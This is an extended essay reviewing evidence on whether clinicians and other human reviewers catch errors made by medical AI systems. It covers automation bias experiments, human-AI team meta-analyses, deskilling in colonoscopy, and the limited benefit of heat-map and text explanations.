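Green calls a tool "trustworthy" if it has passed rigorous tests for the task and its code, training data and development are open to inspection. COMPAS at sentencing belongs in the bottom right corner, because the judge has to balance risk against many other considerations and the formula is secret. The openness requirement would also count against Transpara, however well it performs. Someone who puts tested accuracy first would object that a hospital might then reject a tool that finds more cancers.

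An agency that plans to combine people with the tool would have to show that the combination works. Green suggests quick experiments with lay people to find problems, then experiments with the professionals who will use the tool. The agency would adopt the tool only if it improved the professionals' decisions, and would then monitor overrides, for example to see whether they disadvantage one racial group. Green would presume that human review is ineffective until there is evidence that it works.

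The agency would also publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar requirement for surveillance technology. City departments can't use it until the council has discussed their reports in public and approved its use.

Testing the people and the tool together is the best part of this plan, because a tool's accuracy alone doesn't show whether its reviewers will catch 40% of its errors or none. The presumption against review is harder to justify in medicine, where waiting for experiments could deprive patients of a useful tool or leave an existing one unchecked. A hospital could keep its reviewers while the studies run, as long as it did not treat their presence as proof of safety.

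### Limited roles and spot checks

Price would first tell clinicians exactly what their role is. In the Michigan Law interview, he distinguishes explaining a result kindly to a patient from checking that it is accurate. A doctor may be good at explaining results but bad at checking them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* adds that he would limit such roles so that they don't crowd out clinicians' other work, and would support them with training and monitoring.

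In the longer term, Price wants systems that are safe without constant supervision. Developers would have to test them with little help from clinicians, under conditions like those in a clinic with no specialist. After approval, experts would check random samples of their outputs.

Suppose a network of clinics uses such a system on 20,000 eye photographs a year, and it gives the wrong result for 5% of them, or 1,000. Experts who recheck a random 1,000 photographs will find about 50 errors, enough to place the error rate between roughly 4% and 6%. This takes a twentieth of the work of checking every photograph, and it lets the network decide whether to keep using the system. But about 950 patients still have an uncorrected wrong result. That may be acceptable where patients would otherwise get no eye test, but it is harder to accept in a hospital with specialists available.

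Spot checks also have to continue, because a system's performance can change even if its software does not. Price notes that sepsis predictors became much worse in 2020, when the pandemic changed which patients were in hospital. The FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI devices by January 2026, and he considers current ways of detecting their errors deeply inadequate. The unsupervised systems he describes therefore depend on monitoring that mostly doesn't exist yet.

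### Four conditions and three layers

Three researchers writing in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* set out four things a person needs to review an AI system's outputs. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene.

The conditions are easy to apply to particular reviewers. The judge in *Loomis* had full authority to disregard the score but knew very little about how it worked. The endocrinologist also has authority, though she uses it at her own risk. Nurses who receive sepsis alerts may lack the time. The updated Epic model produces 21 to 35 alerts for each timely correct warning, and reviewing them at three minutes each would take 63 to 105 minutes. A doctor may also be unable to intervene in practice if triage software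 has already moved other patients ahead of hers and she doesn't see her patient until hours later.

A reviewer who meets all four conditions can still misjudge a case, so the conditions are more useful for showing when a hospital shouldn't rely on review at all. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks institutions to also specify who reviews which decisions, when they do so, what information they have, and how they record the result.

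Gaube and colleagues spread oversight over several layers in a framework that came out of a 2025 Dagstuhl seminar. These include real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the overall pattern, and a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects a wrong output and reports it. A clinical safety officer looks for a pattern in such reports, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups. If the problem is serious, the clinical lead suspends the tool and informs the vendor. A compliance officer can use patients' reports to demand that the model be retrained.

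Adding layers of oversight doesn't automatically make a system safer. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system, they found that it had two official overseers and that some responsibilities might fall to neither. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls a wider version of this problem an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody is clearly responsible for testing, monitoring or correcting a medical system. The template can reveal such gaps on paper. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight is effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe, but they did not measure whether using their template does so.

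### The case that does not fit the average

Defenders of individual review reply that institutions look at averages and can miss what a doctor sees in a particular patient. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that longer-term oversight often uses data from days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm. That is too late for the 950 people with uncorrected eye results. The woman with sepsis whose beta-blockers hid her fast heartbeat might have fared no better in a hospital that had tested its triage software and found it accurate overall. Someone still had to notice that she was confused and that her medication made the score unreliable.

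According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the doctors Parsons and Rodman accept in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. They argue that a doctor must still weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the outcome. This is a good reason to keep doctors in charge of treatment, but it doesn't show that they catch diagnostic errors. Price could agree with most of their argument, since he wants clinicians to have roles that suit them.

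The sepsis example also counts against the reply, because the hospital had staff on hand and they followed the score. Handling an unusual case requires a person who can recognise it, but having staff present doesn't guarantee that they will.

But institutions also have a poor record, as the spread of Epic's first sepsis model showed. A committee's approval could give the same false comfort that Green sees in human review. The public vote he proposes might not prevent this, because city councillors are no better placed than judges to assess an error rate. Most of the protection would have to come from the evidence he wants agencies to produce beforehand.

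Hospitals can also use individual judgements to improve the wider checks. A doctor who overrides a low sepsis score because the patient takes beta-blockers protects that patient. If she records her reason and the hospital reads it, it can test the software on all its patients who take beta-blockers and warn other staff.

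## Whether clinicians catch wrong outputs and improve on the AI

A doctor who overrides a low sepsis score because her patient takes beta-blockers is doing what hospitals expect of a reviewer. Hospitals rarely know how often this happens because they usually record only how often doctors agree with the AI system.

### Measuring error detection

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates two things that an agreement rate mixes together. One is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The other is her general readiness to override. The method needs two figures: the hit rate H, which is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and the false-alarm rate FA, which is the share of correct outputs that she overrides. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI work:

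sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer overrides wrong outputs no more often than right ones. A high criterion means she needs a lot of evidence before she overrides anything.

Here are three invented doctors who each review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

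| | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Agreement with the system | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 70 of 100 | 30 of 900 | 90% | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Dr B | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 90% | 0 | 1.3 |
| Dr C | 90 of 100 | 127 of 900 | 78% | 2.4 | −0.1 |

Dr A and Dr B agree with the system equally often, but Dr A catches most of its errors, while Dr B does no better than chance at choosing which outputs to override. Dr C is as good as Dr A at telling right outputs from wrong ones but overrides more readily. After review, 940 of Dr A's cases are right, 820 of Dr B's and 863 of Dr C's, compared with 900 for the system alone. Dr C misses the fewest errors, though, so a hospital might still prefer her where a missed error can kill.

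The theory also gives the best threshold for overriding. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the system is right 90% of the time, the reviewer should override only when the evidence she sees is at least nine times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. For a system that is right 98% of the time, the threshold is 49. If a missed error does nine times as much harm as a needless override, the first system's threshold drops from nine to one. A doctor who overrides less often as her software improves may therefore be reasoning correctly.

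Most experiments report only accuracy and agreement, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) notes that these measures don't show whether a tool has changed how much evidence its users require. Studies of hospitals have the same problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all.

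The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled over the period, which makes the second explanation plausible, but patient mortality did not change. Mortality is an insensitive measure, since a missed small clot often does not kill. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong, and the surest way is to deliberately insert errors.

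### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had only simulated the AI. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

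| Readers' experience | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table allows a rough estimate of sensitivity. The inexperienced readers departed from about 20% of the correct suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, a sensitivity close to zero. The very experienced readers departed from 18% of the correct suggestions and corrected 45.5% of the wrong ones, a sensitivity of about 0.8. These estimates are slightly low because they count a reader who replaced one wrong category with another as having missed the error. Even so, the very experienced readers gave a wrong answer in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

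A smaller study of brain scans found a larger benefit from experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI markings. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation in the arteries as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

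This design is more informative than the mammography one because it includes readings without advice, which show that the false marks misled people who would otherwise have been right. But each group's 30 readings probably came from only three people. The experts could also check a mark easily, since someone who knows the anatomy can follow the marked artery from slice to slice and see that it only divides.

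Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested software that made its own mistakes. They recruited 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable if less than about 25% of the sample is tumour. The participants judged every image without the software, waited at least two weeks, and judged it again with the software's estimate on the screen. They had ten seconds per image for half the images. The software was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

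The software helped on average. Without the time limit, the participants' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with the limit it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But in 67 of the 560 assisted readings, participants moved to the software's side of the 25% line after having been on the other side two weeks earlier, and they were wrong to move more often (38 cases) than right (29).

Those 38 cases make up the 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all readings, including those where the software was right and this kind of error could not occur, so the rate among wrong outputs must be higher. But people who judge the same image twice do not always give the same answer, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the software.

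The time limit made harmful reversals more severe but no more common. There were 19 with the limit and 19 without it, but the average error in these cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points under the limit. Without the limit, participants gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.57 and the software's estimate 0.41. With it, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced staff relied on the software less. Staff who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked the output.

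In all these experiments, the AI makes far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. This could make participants more suspicious than doctors at work, and real reviewers would then catch an even smaller share of errors. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a well-known tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails. But participants also know that no patient will suffer if they are careless, and they usually lack the patient's history, so real reviewers could instead catch a larger share. The experiments are therefore better at showing who catches more errors, and when, than at predicting the rate in any particular clinic.

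### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors now also consult chatbots, which give a diagnosis in fluent prose instead of a score or a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases, but gave these altered versions to only half of the doctors.

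Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. Doctors in the two groups named the correct diagnosis in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. So the errors made the doctors much less accurate, but the doctors still reached the right diagnosis more often than not. Some of them had not seen the errors, since according to NEJM Clinician only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

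The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice or only deprived them of the help that the other group received. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did make that comparison. Correct advice greatly improved the professionals' decisions, while wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than with no advice. The same review reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check.

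People also seem to have little insight into how AI advice affects them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose for 65 of them and fell for 26. Both of these groups reported being influenced by the AI more than the students whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that they had changed their minds, but could not reliably tell whether the change was an improvement.

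*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial that tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained doctors. The doctors again diagnosed six cases with optional advice, now from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly lie between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

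Unlike the written warnings that Wisconsin requires for COMPAS, the traffic light flags doubt about a particular case. The trial cannot separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure, but only the light could show a doctor which three cases to doubt. The light also depends on the other models being right when ChatGPT is wrong. That was probably easy with planted errors, because the researchers inserted them into one model's advice and the other three were unlikely to repeat them. If several models had learned the same mistake from similar data, the light would be green despite the error.

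Evidence from real consultations is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA. When the researchers used doctors' notes to judge whether the chatbot had assisted a consultation, they did barely better than chance, and they conclude that the doctors had not simply adopted its content. But this result provides little evidence about whether doctors catch errors, because a doctor can write notes in her usual way and still accept a mistaken suggestion.

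### Whether doctor and AI together beat the AI

A reviewer can be useful even if she and the AI together are no more accurate than the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues distinguish error detection, where a person identifies inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them, from the more demanding aim of synergy, their word for complementarity. If the pair is less accurate than the AI alone, the reviewer's mistaken overrides outweigh her good ones.

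*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find new studies and extract the results. The two collections hardly overlap. Both report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

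| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly traditional | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Pair compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This second comparison is slightly biased against the pair because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the results, and chance tends to inflate the winner's score. Results also varied widely between experiments. Another weakness of the 2026 analysis is that its human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

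The 2024 analysis found that when people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an experiment that kept the design and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same. In telling bird species apart, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%, so following the AI every time would have been better.

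A reviewer can fail to improve on a very accurate tool simply because it leaves few errors to catch. That cannot explain the difference between the bird and hotel tasks, because the AI made equally many errors in both. More likely, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is bad news for human review in the long run, because more medical tasks will resemble the hotel reviews as AI improves.

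### Why radiologists gained nothing from better software

The most detailed evidence on doctors comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). They paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the reason for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. They measured accuracy as agreement with the majority view of five experienced chest radiologists.

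The AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their errors by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The AI's output helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident, usually correctly, that the patient did not have the condition.

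Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the output as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same X-ray. In a made-up example of how the mistakes interact, a radiologist looks at a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's output, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by nine.

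If the output is new evidence, the probability should rise from 20% to 69%, or odds of 9 to 4. A radiologist who gives it half its proper weight multiplies the odds by three, the square root of nine, instead of nine. She reaches 43%, which is a move in the right direction but too small. If the output reflects only the shadow she has already taken into account, the probability should stay at 20%. She will still raise it to 43%, and may order treatment the patient does not need.

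Too little trust in the AI would therefore never, by itself, make the radiologist worse off than having no AI. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, as Judge Horne risked doing with Loomis's score. This is a gap in the view that experts do not need a system's reasons. Even a skilled and sceptical radiologist cannot avoid double counting unless she knows roughly how much of the output repeats what she has already seen. She could estimate this on average from test data on how much her errors overlap with the software's, but not for the particular shadow she is examining.

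Perfectly combining the radiologists' readings with the AI's output would have raised the AUC only a little, from 0.85 for the AI alone to 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see its output. The AI they used came from a 2019 study, and a stronger one would justify automating more cases.

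### Where AI alone now does better

On written diagnostic cases, AI systems working alone now outperform doctors, including doctors with access to the same systems. An early sign was the trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through up to six cases in an hour. Those with a language model and the usual references had a median score of 76%, and those with the references alone 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

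The model was GPT-4, which its successors have long since surpassed. The doctors had access to the better answer but mostly did not benefit from it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced AI system, so practice may close some of the gap.

Doctors' reluctance to change their opinions also limits how much AI advice helps them. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who had started with a wrong diagnosis corrected it after AI advice in only 35% to 47% of cases, depending on the physician. For every senior doctor in the study, the corrections still outweighed the harmful changes of mind. Doctors thus lose accuracy both through automation bias and by rejecting good advice, and training that only makes them more sceptical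 would increase the loss from rejecting good advice.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) moved from invented cases to real ones. They gave a language model the records of 76 emergency department patients and compared its diagnoses with those of two experienced physicians. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors who did not know the source of each diagnosis rated the model's as equal or better at every stage of care. The gap was widest at triage, when staff know least about the patient. At that stage the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, and the physicians in 50.0% and 55.3%. One of the researchers told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department.

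These results count strongly against the idea that doctors must check an AI's diagnosis because they are better diagnosticians. But the tests left out much of medical practice. The model worked from text alone, and that text existed because nurses and doctors had talked to the patients, examined them and decided what to write down. If nobody had noted that a patient was confused, the model could not have used that fact. The tests also scored diagnoses rather than patients' outcomes. Brodeur and colleagues want trials in live care before hospitals draw conclusions about safety.

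Neither experiment measured review in the strict sense, where a doctor starts from the AI's answer and changes it only for a reason. Goh's doctors could consult a chatbot but didn't have to. A doctor who adds little as a second diagnostician could still prevent harm by stopping the occasional dangerous answer. To test this, researchers would have to count both the dangerous answers that doctors stop and the good answers that they make worse, and few comparisons of doctors with AI report both.

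*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came a little closer to practice by testing an AI that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. It too reports a sign of overreliance. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* is more optimistic. It cites a review in which teams of doctors and AI outperformed either alone, and lists gains in reading mammograms and finding polyps. These gains are compatible with the pooled results, since doctors usually do better with AI than without it, and the team can outperform both where the doctor is still the stronger of the two.

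### Loss of skill

Review also depends on skills that reviewers may lose by using the AI. AHRQ calls this deskilling and gives the example of a radiologist who gradually becomes less able to read scans without software.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. After the introduction, a trial at the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without the AI, based on their date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

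Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. At that difference, about 60 more of every 1,000 similar patients would go home with no adenoma found. The doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers suggest that the doctors had become less attentive when they worked without the AI. That is possible, but the study was observational. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, which was 74% more than in the earlier period, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The trial randomised only the use of AI within the later period, so the later patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas than the earlier ones.

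Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the original 28.4% and is a further reason for caution. Loss of skill should lower detection with AI only if the AI makes up for just part of the loss. A difference in patients or workload would explain both declines more simply. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then measure how well all of them perform without it. Measuring again later would show whether any lost skill returns.

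If the effect is real, it weakens review because continued use of AI could erode the skill doctors need to find adenomas that the software misses. A doctor can look at a harmless fold of the bowel that the software has marked and dismiss the mark. But when the software misses an adenoma, nothing appears on the screen to check, so the patient depends entirely on the doctor's own habit of searching.

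### When reviewers do catch errors

Experience helped in the mammography, aneurysm and pathology studies, which somewhat supports the view that experts can do without a system's reasons. But even the very experienced mammography readers were wrong in most of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. A later analysis of the chest X-ray experiment, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted who would benefit from it. So a doctor's job title or years of service are weak grounds for assuming that the doctor is a good reviewer.

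A doctor's access to other evidence seems to matter at least as much as her experience. In the chest X-ray experiment, seeing the patient's history improved doctors' readings, but seeing the output of the better-performing AI did not. A reviewer who sees only the image the system has already analysed is poorly placed to correct its errors, particularly if the system reads such images better than she does.

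Clinicians are also more likely to catch a wrong output when it is easy to check. The experienced readers who resisted false aneurysm marks could compare each mark with the anatomy around it. A tumour percentage is harder to verify because nobody has time to count the cells, and even experienced staff shifted their estimates towards the software's, more so when they had only ten seconds. A predicted risk of sepsis over the coming hours is harder still to verify, because the doctor can't look at anything that would immediately show whether it is right.

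Reviewers also do better when something points them to the doubtful cases, as the traffic lights did in the second ChatGPT trial. This suggests that expertise can play a modest role when the system is opaque. An expert who has the patient's history, enough time and a reason to doubt a specific output has a fair chance of catching an error. But if she has to approve hundreds of mostly correct outputs from software that outperforms her, she will probably miss many of its errors and overturn some of its correct results.

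## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

To test whether reviewers miss errors because outputs come without reasons, researchers can give two groups the same wrong outputs and show an explanation to only one group. In most such experiments, the explanation has made little difference, but a few kinds of explanation have worked well.

### What explanations show and leave out

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves out |
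|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The parts of an image that most influenced the output | What the system found there |
| List of influential factors | How far each recorded fact raised or lowered the score | Whether those amounts are right, and anything that nobody recorded |
| Similar past cases | Earlier patients whose data most resemble this patient's | Whether the resemblance matters medically |
| Written reasoning | An argument for the answer in ordinary language | Whether that argument produced the answer |

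SHAP is a common method for listing the factors behind a prediction. As Hatherley and colleagues describe it, SHAP divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among those factors. For example, a hospital's software might estimate the average patient's risk of sepsis at 4% and one patient's at 16%. SHAP could attribute 9 points of the difference to a fast heartbeat, 5 to a high temperature and 1 to age, and subtract 3 for normal blood pressure. A nurse who knows that the patient has just climbed the stairs can see that the heartbeat accounts for most of the increase. But the list doesn't show whether 9 points is a sensible amount for that heart rate, and it can't include the patient's confusion if nobody entered it in the record.

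Similar past cases are easier to understand. A dermatologist might see the five earlier photographs that the software rates most similar to the one of her patient's mole, including four that show cancers. She can compare them by eye, but the software may have matched the lighting instead of the moles.

### Heat maps from biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested heat maps on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (lasting damage to the lungs and airways) was to be a cause.

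The researchers presented the first two cases without AI to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with a heat map over the X-ray (226 people).

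Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table gives their accuracy with AI, and the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The biased predictions mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases the patients did not have, The Hospitalist reports. The heat maps from the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, such as bones whose low density revealed the patient's age. In one University of Michigan example, the patient did not have pneumonia and the map highlighted features outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps to be obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model.

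If heat maps help people recognise a bad model, they should help much more with the biased models than with the accurate one. But the gains were similar, at about 2 points with the biased models and 1.5 with the accurate one. This does not prove that the maps were useless, because their true effect with the biased models could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A gain of 7.2 would make up for almost two-thirds of the damage those models did.

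The participants also had the patient's history and laboratory results, which should have helped them notice a wrong prediction, but their accuracy still fell by 11 points. However, they were answering an online survey, had a median age of 34, and were not radiologists. A hospital doctor may not realise that a bright patch over bone means the model is using the patient's age. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

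Specialists don't always benefit from heat maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance, and practice might explain it, since the heat maps came last.

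A study by Senoner and co-authors, which Hatherley and colleagues cite, had a better result. Radiologists looking for lesions on chest X-rays did better by 4.7 percentage points when the AI's output came with a heat map. They became more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

Many other studies do not measure errors. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness. Those ratings do not show that the clinicians could use the maps to spot a wrong output.

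### Who reads explanations and who changes their mind

Explanations can't help reviewers who don't read them, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found partly by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* The researchers paid people online to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, using facts such as grades, family background and debts. Each participant judged 15 students, making a first choice alone and a final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Of the 283 people included in the analysis, some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each factor had mattered, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text.

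To check whether participants were paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Across all the cases, they took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. If people read explanations only when they disagree with the AI, the explanations cannot expose errors that they share with it.

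When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 43% of the time. Compared with no explanation, text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and bar charts by about 4.9, while highlighting had no clear effect. All three formats gave the same kind of information, which suggests that people responded to the presentation more than the content. The comparison is imperfect because the text and bar chart groups used a real model, while the researchers scripted the AI's suggestions for the highlighting and no-explanation groups.

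Reviewers need to switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The last column gives their sensitivity (d′) in the cases of disagreement, where zero is no better than chance:

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48% | 34% | 0.4 |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 0.1 |
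| Text explanation, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 0.4 |

The text persuaded people without AI experience to follow it almost regardless of whether it was right. Those with experience were harder to persuade, but no better than participants as a whole at telling whether it was right. These subgroups are small, and Spillner and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory. The participants were not experts on students, nor were they doctors or judges.

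Following a wrong suggestion can be reasonable. Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their first choice and 72.3% on their final one, but they would have reached about 73% by always following the AI. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to calling reliance "inappropriate" whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. They would instead judge reliance by whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better. By that standard, the inexperienced readers behaved sensibly, though they added nothing to the AI's accuracy.

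### Checking an answer and working it out

Fok and Weld also propose a reason why some explanations work and most do not. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person check the answer with less effort than it would take to work it out from scratch.

In one example, an AI judges whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI draws its route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the maze may still have another route, so the person has to search for one. But they spend most of their effort on mazes where the AI has made a mistake.

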